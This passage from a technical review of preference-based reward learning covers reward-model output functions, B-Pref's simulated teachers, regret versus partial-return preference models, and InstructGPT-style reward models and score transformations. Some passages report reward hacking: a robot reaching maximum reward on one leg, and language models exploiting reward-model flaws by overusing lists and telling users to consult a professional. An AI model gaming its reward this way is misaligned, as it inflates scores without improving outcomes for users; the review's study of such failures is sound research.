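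But a bounded reward can still change. If a gait's reward drops from 0.9 to 0.3 because the agent has found better gaits, the critic has to relearn the gait's value even though the gait is the same.

### Alternatives to tanh

A linear output with rescaling, as in the 2017 system, does not saturate, so it can always give better behaviour a higher reward. But after rescaling, the differences between the agent's rewards no longer match those the link function used during fitting, whereas a tanh applies to both. Rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the standard deviation comes from recent behaviour and the robot now walks well at every step, the deviation is small, and dividing by it stretches tiny variations to the usual reward scale.

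A squared penalty on the scores gives the fit a finite optimum. With a penalty of 0.01d², where d is the gap between the two scores, the best gap on a pair with no conflicting labels is about 2.8. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) train a network to correct a rough reward that an engineer or a language model has written in advance. They derive a squared penalty to keep the correction small, but then use a tanh instead. The two behave differently, because a squared penalty pulls every correction towards zero, while a tanh leaves small corrections almost unchanged and blocks large ones completely.

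Because of that hard limit, the learned correction can be too small to outweigh an error in the rough reward. If the rough reward favours the worse behaviour by 3 per step, a correction between −1 and 1 can change the difference by at most 2, so the worse behaviour still gets the higher reward. To guard against this, Cao and colleagues divide the rough reward by its running standard deviation whenever that deviation exceeds 1, but they don't rescale the learned correction.

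A third option is to penalise change instead of size. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, replace the judge with a set of automatic tests, such as whether a robot's torso stays above a certain height. A program ranks whole episodes by their test results. One network learns a score for each episode from these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a second network learns to divide that score among the steps. The penalty on the first network is the sum of

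(new score of the episode − its score before the update)²

This also discourages the network from shifting all the scores by a constant, which comparisons alone would permit. It doesn't set an upper limit, however, because the reference point moves after each update. Consistent labels can still raise the scores, but more slowly.

When Yu and colleagues removed the penalty in an ablation, the scores grew uncontrollably, training became unstable and the robot performed worse. This is direct evidence that diverging scores cause problems in practice. In another variant, they learned step rewards directly from the comparisons, as PEBBLE does, and performance also fell. They attribute this to the tanh that such networks usually have, which forces the network to keep rescaling its rewards to make room for better behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the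 direct variant also had different inputs, a different training target and no drift penalty, any of which could have caused the drop.

### Tests of the output function

In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) compared four bounded functions: sigmoid, tanh, a stretched tanh and arctan. Their teacher was a program that sorted single clips into classes such as "good" and "bad" instead of comparing pairs. Their code is based on the B-Pref reward network, which has a tanh only in the output layer, so they probably changed that layer. Arctan gave the best and most consistent results. On a simulated cheetah with two rating classes, the return rose from 130 to almost 300.

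Arctan flattens more slowly than tanh (at an input of 3, its slope is 0.1, against 0.01 for tanh), so the result fits the idea that saturation does harm. But the evidence is weak, because the cheetah with two classes always returned more than 350 in the same paper's tests of other settings, so the baseline of 130 may reflect unlucky runs. The results also provide little evidence about the cap on predicted preferences, because the ratings method rescales each batch of clip scores to run from 0 to 1 before fitting them, which cancels the output function's range.

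None of this settles whether tanh is better than a linear output, because neither Rose and colleagues nor the PEBBLE experiments tested a linear output. A clean test would train both versions on the same comparisons, with the same clip length and penalty on weights, and would include a linear version with rescaled rewards. Without such a test, the case for tanh rests on the mathematical argument about diverging scores and on its use in systems that work. Tanh remains common. For example, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) use it in *PB²*, a method that trains several agents at once to produce more varied clips.

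### B-Pref's simulated teacher

The PEBBLE experiments mostly used a teacher that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around less reliable ones. Their simulated teacher knows the task's true reward and answers each comparison in four stages:

1. It skips the pair if both clips have a true return below a threshold.
2. It calls the clips equal if their true returns differ by less than a second threshold.
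3. Otherwise, it picks a clip at random, with probabilities given by the formula below.
4. It reverses its choice with probability ε.

For clips of H steps, the formula in the third stage is

P(A preferred) = σ(β × [G(A) − G(B)]), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t), summed over steps t = 1 to H

This is Bradley-Terry with two additions. The rationality constant β sets how consistent the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the clip with the higher return. The discount γ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of a clip. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps get 65% of the total weight and the first step gets almost none.

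The benchmark has six teachers. Five of them each depart from the perfect one in a single way.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the higher true return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | first threshold above 0 | Rejects pairs in which both clips are poor |
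| Equal | second threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

Each threshold is 10% of the return the current agent would collect on average in a clip of that length, so both rise as the agent improves.

Teachers with the same β can differ greatly in accuracy, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the true reward. The reward is at most 1 per step in the walking tasks, but reaches 10 in the robot-arm tasks whose rewards Cao and colleagues write out. Suppose one clip is better by 2% of the maximum at every step. On a walking task with 50-step clips, the returns differ by 1, and the Stoc teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time. On an arm task with 25-step clips, the returns differ by 5, and the teacher picks the better clip 99.3% of the time.

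### Results by teacher

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. PEBBLE did better than the 2017 method in most environments.

On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the Oracle, even though they gave fewer definite answers. One possible explanation is that the scores diverge. The Oracle picks a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, and the network can fit such a label confidently only by scaling up its rewards. A tie has the opposite effect because its loss is lowest when the two clips have equal scores. If the network scores tied clips slightly differently, scaling up the rewards increases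 the loss, so ties keep the scale of the scores finite.

Random answers on close pairs are more harmful than ties. Driss and colleagues had their teacher pick at random whenever two returns differed by less than a set fraction of the larger one. On average, random answers pull the network in the same direction as ties, because each clip is favoured half the time. But each answer is a confident label, and with only 100 comparisons the errors don't average out. With the threshold at 10%, PEBBLE reached a return of about 350 on a two-legged walking task, against about 750 for their own method, which produces clips that differ more, so fewer pairs fall below the threshold.

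Cao and colleagues measured the effect of a teacher's mistakes on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. An agent given the true reward succeeded every time. An existing preference-based method succeeded 16% of the time when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, and 2% when it reversed 15%. Adding a rough handwritten reward raised success to 99% at the lower error rate and 46% at the higher one, presumably because the agent no longer depended on the labels alone.

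In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing to counter the Mistake teacher's errors on a walking task and found only marginal gains. They cite the 2017 paper for the technique, but label smoothing changes the training targets, while the 2017 rule changed the link, so this result is not evidence against the 2017 rule.

### When teacher and learner share a formula

The Stoc teacher generates its labels with the same preference formula used to train the reward network. On the walking tasks, where true rewards run from 0 to 1, a tanh network can represent the teacher exactly by subtracting one half from every reward. With enough varied comparisons, maximum likelihood would then recover the true reward up to a constant. If the method fails in this setting, it needs more data or trains badly. Success cannot show that the formula describes people's choices, since the labels were generated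 with it.

The other teachers partly remedy this. Mistake and Myopic depart from the learner's formula, and Lee and colleagues don't give the learner any information about which teacher it has. But all six teachers score a clip by adding up the true reward, sometimes with extra weight on the end. None of them scores a clip by whether the robot made sensible decisions, or changes its standards as the robot improves. Their random errors are also independent, so they average out over many questions about similar pairs, but a person's consistent bias would remain.

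A simulated teacher also has any flaw in the benchmark's reward. In the PEBBLE experiments, an agent trained on the standard walking reward achieved the maximum score while using only one leg, and a teacher built from that reward would have rated this gait highly. When the researchers judged the comparisons themselves, they needed 200 to train an agent that walked on both legs.

Human judgments can still depend on the reward formula. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to give 400 judgments of a robot arm opening a window, and their method learned faster from these than PEBBLE did. But the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation as a "soft reference", so the volunteers could have picked the clip with the higher number.

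## The delivery experiment: reward collected or quality of decisions

Christiano and colleagues, like the PEBBLE team, scored a clip by adding up its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge a clip by how good the agent's decisions are.

Their simplest example is a grid where an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. In one clip it moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both clips collect −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that judges will split evenly, although almost anyone would prefer the first. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car that escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip stops before the impact, so it has the higher partial return. Similarly,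 if the only reward in chess comes at the end of the game, nearly every clip has a partial return of zero.

### Regret

Regret measures how much expected reward the agent loses through its decisions. The value of a state, V\*(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. An action's advantage is the negative of its regret.

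If every action has a certain outcome, Q\*(s, a) is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. Adding up the regret over a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T gives

[V\*(s₀) − r₀ − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − r₁ − V\*(s₂)] + … = V\*(s₀) − partial return − V\*(s_T)

The values of the states in between cancel, which leaves the start value minus the reward collected minus the end value. Suppose the agent in the grid starts five moves from the goal, so its start value is −5. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 + 2 + 3 = 0, and two steps away have a regret of −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. The preference model keeps the logistic link:

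P(A preferred) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

It predicts that 98% of judges prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the start values cancel and the end values are zero. The choice between them therefore matters most for short clips taken from the middle of a task.

When outcomes depend on chance, the start-minus-end formula includes the effect of luck, so buying a winning lottery ticket would have negative regret. Under the general definition, the sum of V\* − Q\*, the regret of the purchase depends on the odds instead. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge decisions by either the result or the odds, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

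### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Even if judges followed a preference model exactly and compared every possible pair of clips many times, the reward function that best fits their answers might differ from the true one. A preference model is identifiable if the reward function fitted to such answers always leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. An optimal clip has zero regret and every other clip has positive regret, so the answers rank the optimal clips highest. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the answers must rank the same clips highest, and therefore make the same actions optimal. The proof holds with or without random errors, as long as the clip with lower regret is chosen more than half the time.

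Partial return fails the test because judges can give the same answers even when the better action changes. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but if the prize were 9, the safe action would be better by 0.5. In both cases, judges who compare the outcomes by partial return, without errors, prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. Judges who follow regret prefer both risky clips when the prize is 11, even the one that ends in a loss, but prefer the safe clip when the prize is 9.

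Partial return can still work here if judges make random errors, because how often they choose the clip with the lower return depends on the size of the rewards. Estimating that rate may take a great many comparisons, however. Under the plain logistic link, judges would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9.

Knox and colleagues also tested this problem in simulation, with 3,000 comparisons on each of ten small grids. The agent could take a safe exit with a reward of 50 or a risky exit with an equal chance of 1,000 or −50. Regret always led to a near-optimal policy and partial return never did, whether or not the labels contained random errors. When the risky exit's possible rewards were 100 and −1,000, partial return failed on all ten grids with error-free labels but succeeded on all ten with noisy ones.

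The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly for a reward of −3, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, and the direct route is better if each has a reward of −2. Judges who compare single steps without errors prefer a detour step to the direct one in both cases, so their preferences don't show which route is better. Comparing longer clips would settle this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for clips of any fixed length.

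### Tasks that can end early

A more practical failure is that comparisons of equal-length clips do not determine the zero point of the rewards, with or without random errors. In the grid example, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes it from −1 to +1. The agent then gains reward for as long as it stays away from the goal, so the best behaviour changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it.

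The problem disappears if every episode has the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often fix the length of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because a shift that changes the optimal actions also changes which clips have zero regret.

Under the partial return model, clips that end early can help determine the reward's zero point. Suppose one clip reaches the goal after one step and another continues for three. The designer pads the shorter clip with two dummy steps whose reward is fixed at zero. Adding a constant c to every real step then raises one total by c and the other by 3c, so the predicted preference changes with c.

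This remedy assumes that judges treat the time after the end as worth nothing. A person may value that time if they think a robot could start another useful job once it finishes.

### The delivery task

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a task with a known reward. A delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1, or 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. The task is therefore a fairly demanding test of the regret model, which assumes that judges recognise optimal decisions.

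Workers on Mechanical Turk learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Of the 143 workers, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers used the true reward to calculate each clip's partial return and regret, and measured how well each model predicted held-out answers. They fitted a separate scaling factor for each model, so the units of the scores gave neither an advantage. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the judge's answers, calculated from the loss.

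| Preference model | Test loss | Typical probability of the judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts the answers better than partial return, but neither model predicts them well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since any of these models has a loss of at least 0.69 when the answer is "same". The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which regret and partial return favour different clips, so regret's advantage might be smaller on random pairs.

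A separate test supports the main claim. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, judges tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). So people consider where a clip starts and ends, as well as what the agent collects along the way.

The model with three fitted weights has one each for the start value, the partial return and the end value. Under regret, these would be −1, 1 and 1, and under partial return they would be 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, rescaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave the end of a clip almost as much weight as they would under regret, but the start only about half as much. They may find it easier to see that a van is close to its destination at the end than to allow for how close it was at the beginning.

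The same data provide a rare test of the 2017 error rate. Knox and colleagues added a constant probability of a random answer to all three models and fitted that probability. The test losses stayed the same to three decimal places. However, the researchers had already excluded everyone who preferred hitting a sheep, and the error rate is meant to capture such careless answers on easy pairs.

### From predictions to policies

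To test whether better predictions lead to better behaviour, Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the human answers, calculated the best policy for each, and scored that policy with the true reward. On their scale, random driving scores 0, optimal driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average was almost always slightly higher. With between 18 and 91 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model.

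The researchers first collected 1,437 preferences between clips with the same number of moves before any ending. From these, partial return learned a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. The researchers then collected more comparisons solely to improve partial return, including pairs of clips that ended at different times. When they later removed only the pairs with early endings from the full set, the scores were again −12.7 and 0.999. The missing zero point was therefore enough to cause partial return's failure, which a better choice of clips corrected.

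Knox and colleagues ran a larger test with simulated judges on 100 randomly generated delivery maps. Each preference model generated the labels for its own training data, so the labels matched the model's assumptions. The table shows the number of maps on which each model reached a near-optimal policy.

| Comparisons per map | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
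| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

This shows that regret-based answers are more informative, but not that people actually give them. When the researchers trained each model on labels generated by the other, the partial return model learned better than the regret model did. The regret model may therefore perform worse than the partial return model when judges don't follow the model's assumptions.

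Regret's advantage over partial return also depends on clip length. These clips had three steps, but with 20-step clips and error-free labels, the two models performed about equally well. Longer clips include more of each decision's consequences, so partial return leaves out less. PEBBLE used 50-step clips for its walking robots, so the delivery results may have little relevance there.

Regret is also harder to compute. The optimal values depend on the reward function, which changes at every training update, so calculating them exactly would mean solving the task again each time. Knox and colleagues approximated them by preparing a set of policies in advance (70 for the main delivery map) and recording how often, on average, each policy would lead to coins, sheep and so on from each cell. Multiplying these counts by the current reward weights gives an estimate of each policy's total reward,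 and the highest estimate is used in place of the optimal value.

This works when the reward has six weights and the grid has 100 cells. Even at this size, training was slower than with partial return, and the loss repeatedly fell and then jumped, so the researchers kept the weights with the lowest loss. They expect larger tasks to benefit from methods used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations and faces the same difficulty.

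### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The regret model also assumes that judges know what optimal play looks like. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this is often unrealistic, because one reason to build AI systems is to make decisions that people can't make well.

They give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it moves left. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes the judge does too, can explain this preference only by wrongly inferring a large reward at the left edge.

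Their alternative scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

partial return + V(final state)

Here V is the judge's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The learner fits r and V together from the comparisons. In the treasure example, the left edge gets a high V, while the treasure gets the reward. Comparisons between clips that end in the same state help separate the two functions, because V cancels, leaving only the rewards.

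Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences over endless futures. The second is that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one fixed set of beliefs about the agent and its surroundings, in which the starting point doesn't affect long-run behaviour. These beliefs can be wrong, because errors in them change the recovered reward only by a constant, which is harmless if behaviour never ends.

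They also work out whether each model would recover the right goals if the judges chose in some other way. The table assumes unlimited data and, in the two regret rows, a learner that knows how the environment works.

| How judges choose | Partial return recovers the goal | Regret recovers the goal | Bootstrapped return recovers the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
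| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table, but it can need a lot of data. In a simulation on a 25-cell grid, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. It recovered the same goal from two simulated judges, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. Knox and colleagues needed far fewer comparisons because they learned six weights instead of a separate reward and value for every cell.

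Evidence from real judges is limited. In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues also tried scoring each clip by its partial return plus the optimal value of its final state. Scoring by regret led to equally good or better policies at every dataset size. But the version with final-state values assumed those values were correct, so it did not test the main benefit of bootstrapped return, which is that it allows for judges with mistaken beliefs.

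*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that people add the reward in a clip to a rough estimate of what the policy they are watching will earn next. This requires even less of the judge. Someone who sees a robot stumbling towards a goal needs to guess only how that robot will continue, not how an ideal one would.

The method trains the policy without a reward model. It collects several judgments of the same pair, converts the share of votes into log-odds, and treats the result as the difference in return. The logistic link therefore matters more than usual, because the method inverts it directly instead of fitting scores to many pairs. With 50 votes per pair, as in the robot experiments, a split of 49 to 1 implies a gap of 3.9, and a unanimous vote implies an infinite gap.

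Assmus and colleagues also derive a trade-off in clip length. With clips of L steps, a total viewing budget of N steps and a discount factor γ, the error in the estimated return is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where ν is the largest possible error in the judge's estimate of the future. Longer clips reduce the weight of that estimate, but the judge sees fewer of them. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.96 for 5-step clips and 0.61 for 50-step clips. In tests on a simulated cheetah, the best clip length increased with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts.

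In long episodes on three simulated robots, SP3O with a suitable clip length beat three methods that compare whole episodes. However, the simulated judges based their estimates on the rewards that the robot went on to collect, so the tests don't show what happens when a person extrapolates badly.

### Changing the judges or the weights

Another approach is to change how people judge so that their answers fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this: showing people each clip's partial return or regret, training them to follow one of the models, and changing only the wording of the question.

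Displaying the numbers and training people both produced answers that closely matched the chosen model. Changing the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. Displaying the numbers is impractical because it requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training doesn't have that problem, but it may not carry over well. When people had to apply it to a new task, their answers no longer fitted one of the two models, possibly because the exercise was tiring.

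These results give more reason to doubt the window-opening study by Cao and colleagues, whose volunteers saw each clip's total reward on screen. They also make it harder to say which formula describes people in general, because the formula that fits depends partly on what researchers tell them.

The weights in the formula can also vary. Partial return gives every step in a clip the same weight, while B-Pref's short-sighted teacher gives later steps more. Preference Transformer, a 2023 method by Changyeon Kim and colleagues, learns the weights from the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe Preference Transformer's score as a weighted sum of "non-Markovian" rewards, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier.

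If a robot drops an object, such a model can give that moment more weight than the uneventful steps around it. It can also learn that a good action matters more after a mistake. But the agent needs to keep track of its history, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. Learned weights also don't separate a judge's goals from the judge's expectations. If people prefer clips that end near the goal, the model can assign a high reward to being near it.

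### When an advantage serves as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems built on partial return succeed even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and apply the logistic link to the difference between the two totals. A network trained on regret-based answers therefore learns each action's advantage, even if its designer calls the output a reward.

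This mistake can be harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. An agent that treats advantages as rewards can therefore collect at most zero, and only by always choosing an optimal action. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future is worth zero from every state.

Advantages can even be easier to learn from than the true reward, because they show immediately whether an action was good. In simulations on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from a learned advantage than from the true reward. This may help explain why some of the 2017 robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one.

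A network learns the advantages only approximately, and comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine their zero point. If the best action in some states scores above zero, the agent may repeat a loop with a positive total forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared the mistaken use of learned advantages as rewards with the correct use, which is to pick the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those differences fitted their prediction based on loops. Adding clips with dummy steps after the end of the episode moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

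Picking the action with the highest advantage requires no reinforcement learning, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change which action is picked. Contrastive preference learning, a related method, trains a policy directly from regret-based comparisons.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to chat assistants. Judges compare single answers, so each clip has one step, and training maximises the score of the next answer as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because training should also account for later turns, and one-step comparisons contain no information about how much to discount them. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the answer's expected effect on the rest of the conversation, so maximising it one answer at a time is correct.

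The training code is the same under both readings, but the scores mean different things. If the scores are advantages, a score of zero means that an answer is the best available for its prompt, even if it is not a good answer. Adding up scores over a conversation, or comparing them between prompts, would then measure how far the answers fell short of the best ones, so a perfect answer to a trivial question would score the same as a perfect answer to an important one.

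## InstructGPT and after: an unbounded score, squashed before reinforcement learning

The PEBBLE team ended its reward network in a tanh, but reward models for chat assistants usually have a linear output. The best-known early example is the reward model for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Later researchers found reasons to limit the scores, but they applied the limit after training the reward model, just before reinforcement learning.

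Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked model answers to 33,000 user prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. In the final test, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

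### One number from a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes an internal state h, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Its last layer turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores predict the next token. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed this vocabulary layer and put a linear layer with one output in its place:

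r = w·h + b

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Developers usually take h at the final token, because a model that processes text from left to right has processed the whole answer only at that point. Lambert describes this as the default design today. The new layer is tiny, and the layers below it keep what the language model has already learned about text.

The gap between two answers' scores is w·(h(A) − h(B)). The constant b cancels, so comparisons can't determine it. Ouyang and colleagues set b after training so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average. This fixes one zero point for the whole reward model, but the zero point for each prompt is still unknown. A contractor's example could score 3 on one prompt and −3 on another without being better or worse.

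### All the pairs from one ranking

The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons, less any ties, which the researchers dropped. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

L = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The division stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

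At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of the K answers to a prompt belongs to K − 1 pairs, so the model was updated on the same text up to eight times in that pass. The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch, so that each answer contributed to only one update. This also saved computation, because with K = 9, nine runs of the network score all 36 pairs.

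In a test of generalisation, such reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was probably little room for improvement.

### Why the output stays linear

A tanh did little harm in the robot tasks because the model added up rewards over as many as 50 steps. In InstructGPT, however, each episode is a single step with one prompt, one answer and one reward, so a tanh would cap the predicted preference at 88% and a sigmoid at 73%.

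For a typical pair, a tanh might be enough. If every pair were equally hard, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean each contractor picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.6. But some pairs are much easier than others. If 99 out of 100 judges prefer a correct answer to a nonsensical one, the gap should be 4.6.

Long rankings need an even wider range of scores. Suppose nine answers are ranked so that each beats the next 75% of the time. Each answer must then score 1.1 higher than the next, so the best and worst are 8.8 apart. If the scores had to be evenly spaced from −1 to 1, each gap would shrink to 0.25, and the model would predict that each answer beats the next only 56% of the time.

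A linear output avoids this problem but lets the gaps between scores grow without limit when labels are consistent. In InstructGPT, disagreement among the contractors limited those gaps, and Ouyang and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because further passes quickly led to overfitting.

### Pairs that look alike

The linear layer affects which comparisons the model learns most from. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the gradient for w has size

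(1 − P) × ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖

where P is the predicted probability of the judge's choice. The first factor is the prediction error, which ought to control the size of the update. The second is the distance between the two answers' internal states. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, but one pair is five times as far apart, that pair produces a gradient five times as large. Its score gap then moves 25 times as far, because the gap also depends on the distance.

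This formula is exact for the last layer. For the rest of the network, the researchers prove only an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the internal states vary smoothly. They therefore also measured the gradients and found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients increased with distance.

The pattern is worst for pairs that differ in one decisive detail. Of the four categories of test pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest internal states and the smallest gradients. An example is a correct program paired with the same program containing a mistake. The internal states for safety pairs were much further apart, since a refusal is very different from a harmful answer.

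The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's own distance. Xie and colleagues tested it on two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of model and dataset. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points, and accuracy on chat and safety pairs fell in one combination. Gradient clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, achieved about half of NormBT's gain on reasoning in the one setting where they tried it.

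NormBT could also amplify noise. Two answers may be close because they are equally good. The judge's choice between them is then nearly random, but NormBT gives it more weight. RewardBench's reasoning pairs each contain one right and one wrong answer, so they don't test for this problem.

### Reshaping the score after training

Once the reward model is fitted, a developer can pass its scores through any increasing function before reinforcement learning. The order of the answers to a prompt stays the same, but the result of reinforcement learning changes. If u is the transformed score, the best policy under the penalised objective is

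π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(u/λ)

where π_ref is the reference policy and λ is the penalty strength. The difference in u between two answers therefore determines how far training shifts probability from one to the other.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive a choice of u in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. They want training to make good answers more likely, by multiplying each answer's original probability by

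P(good)^(1/λ)

This matches the best policy above if

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The transformation matters most for answers that already score well. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With λ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors.

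The logarithm also helps when there are two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the two judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both respects. If one answer beats its reference 90% of the time on both measures, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other, their raw scores add up to the same total. The transformed scores favour the balanced answer, because its probability of being good in both respects is 1.8 times as high.

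Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference score was that of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They varied the penalty strength and compared models that had moved equally far from the reference policy. Models trained on the transformed reward did better at every distance, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model.

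The transformation also reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to raise its score without improving its answers. Models trained on raw scores increasingly formatted answers as lists and told users to consult a professional. Models trained on the transformed reward did both much less often.

### A bounded reward that levels off

The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of zero but no lower bound. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward should be bounded on both sides and should grow quickly at first, then level off.

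The argument for bounding the reward is that very large rewards make the critic's predictions of future reward worse, and these errors then destabilise the policy. The researchers support this with a theorem that the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², but with their discount factor γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, so it explains little. A simpler and stronger argument is that each answer receives one score, and a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

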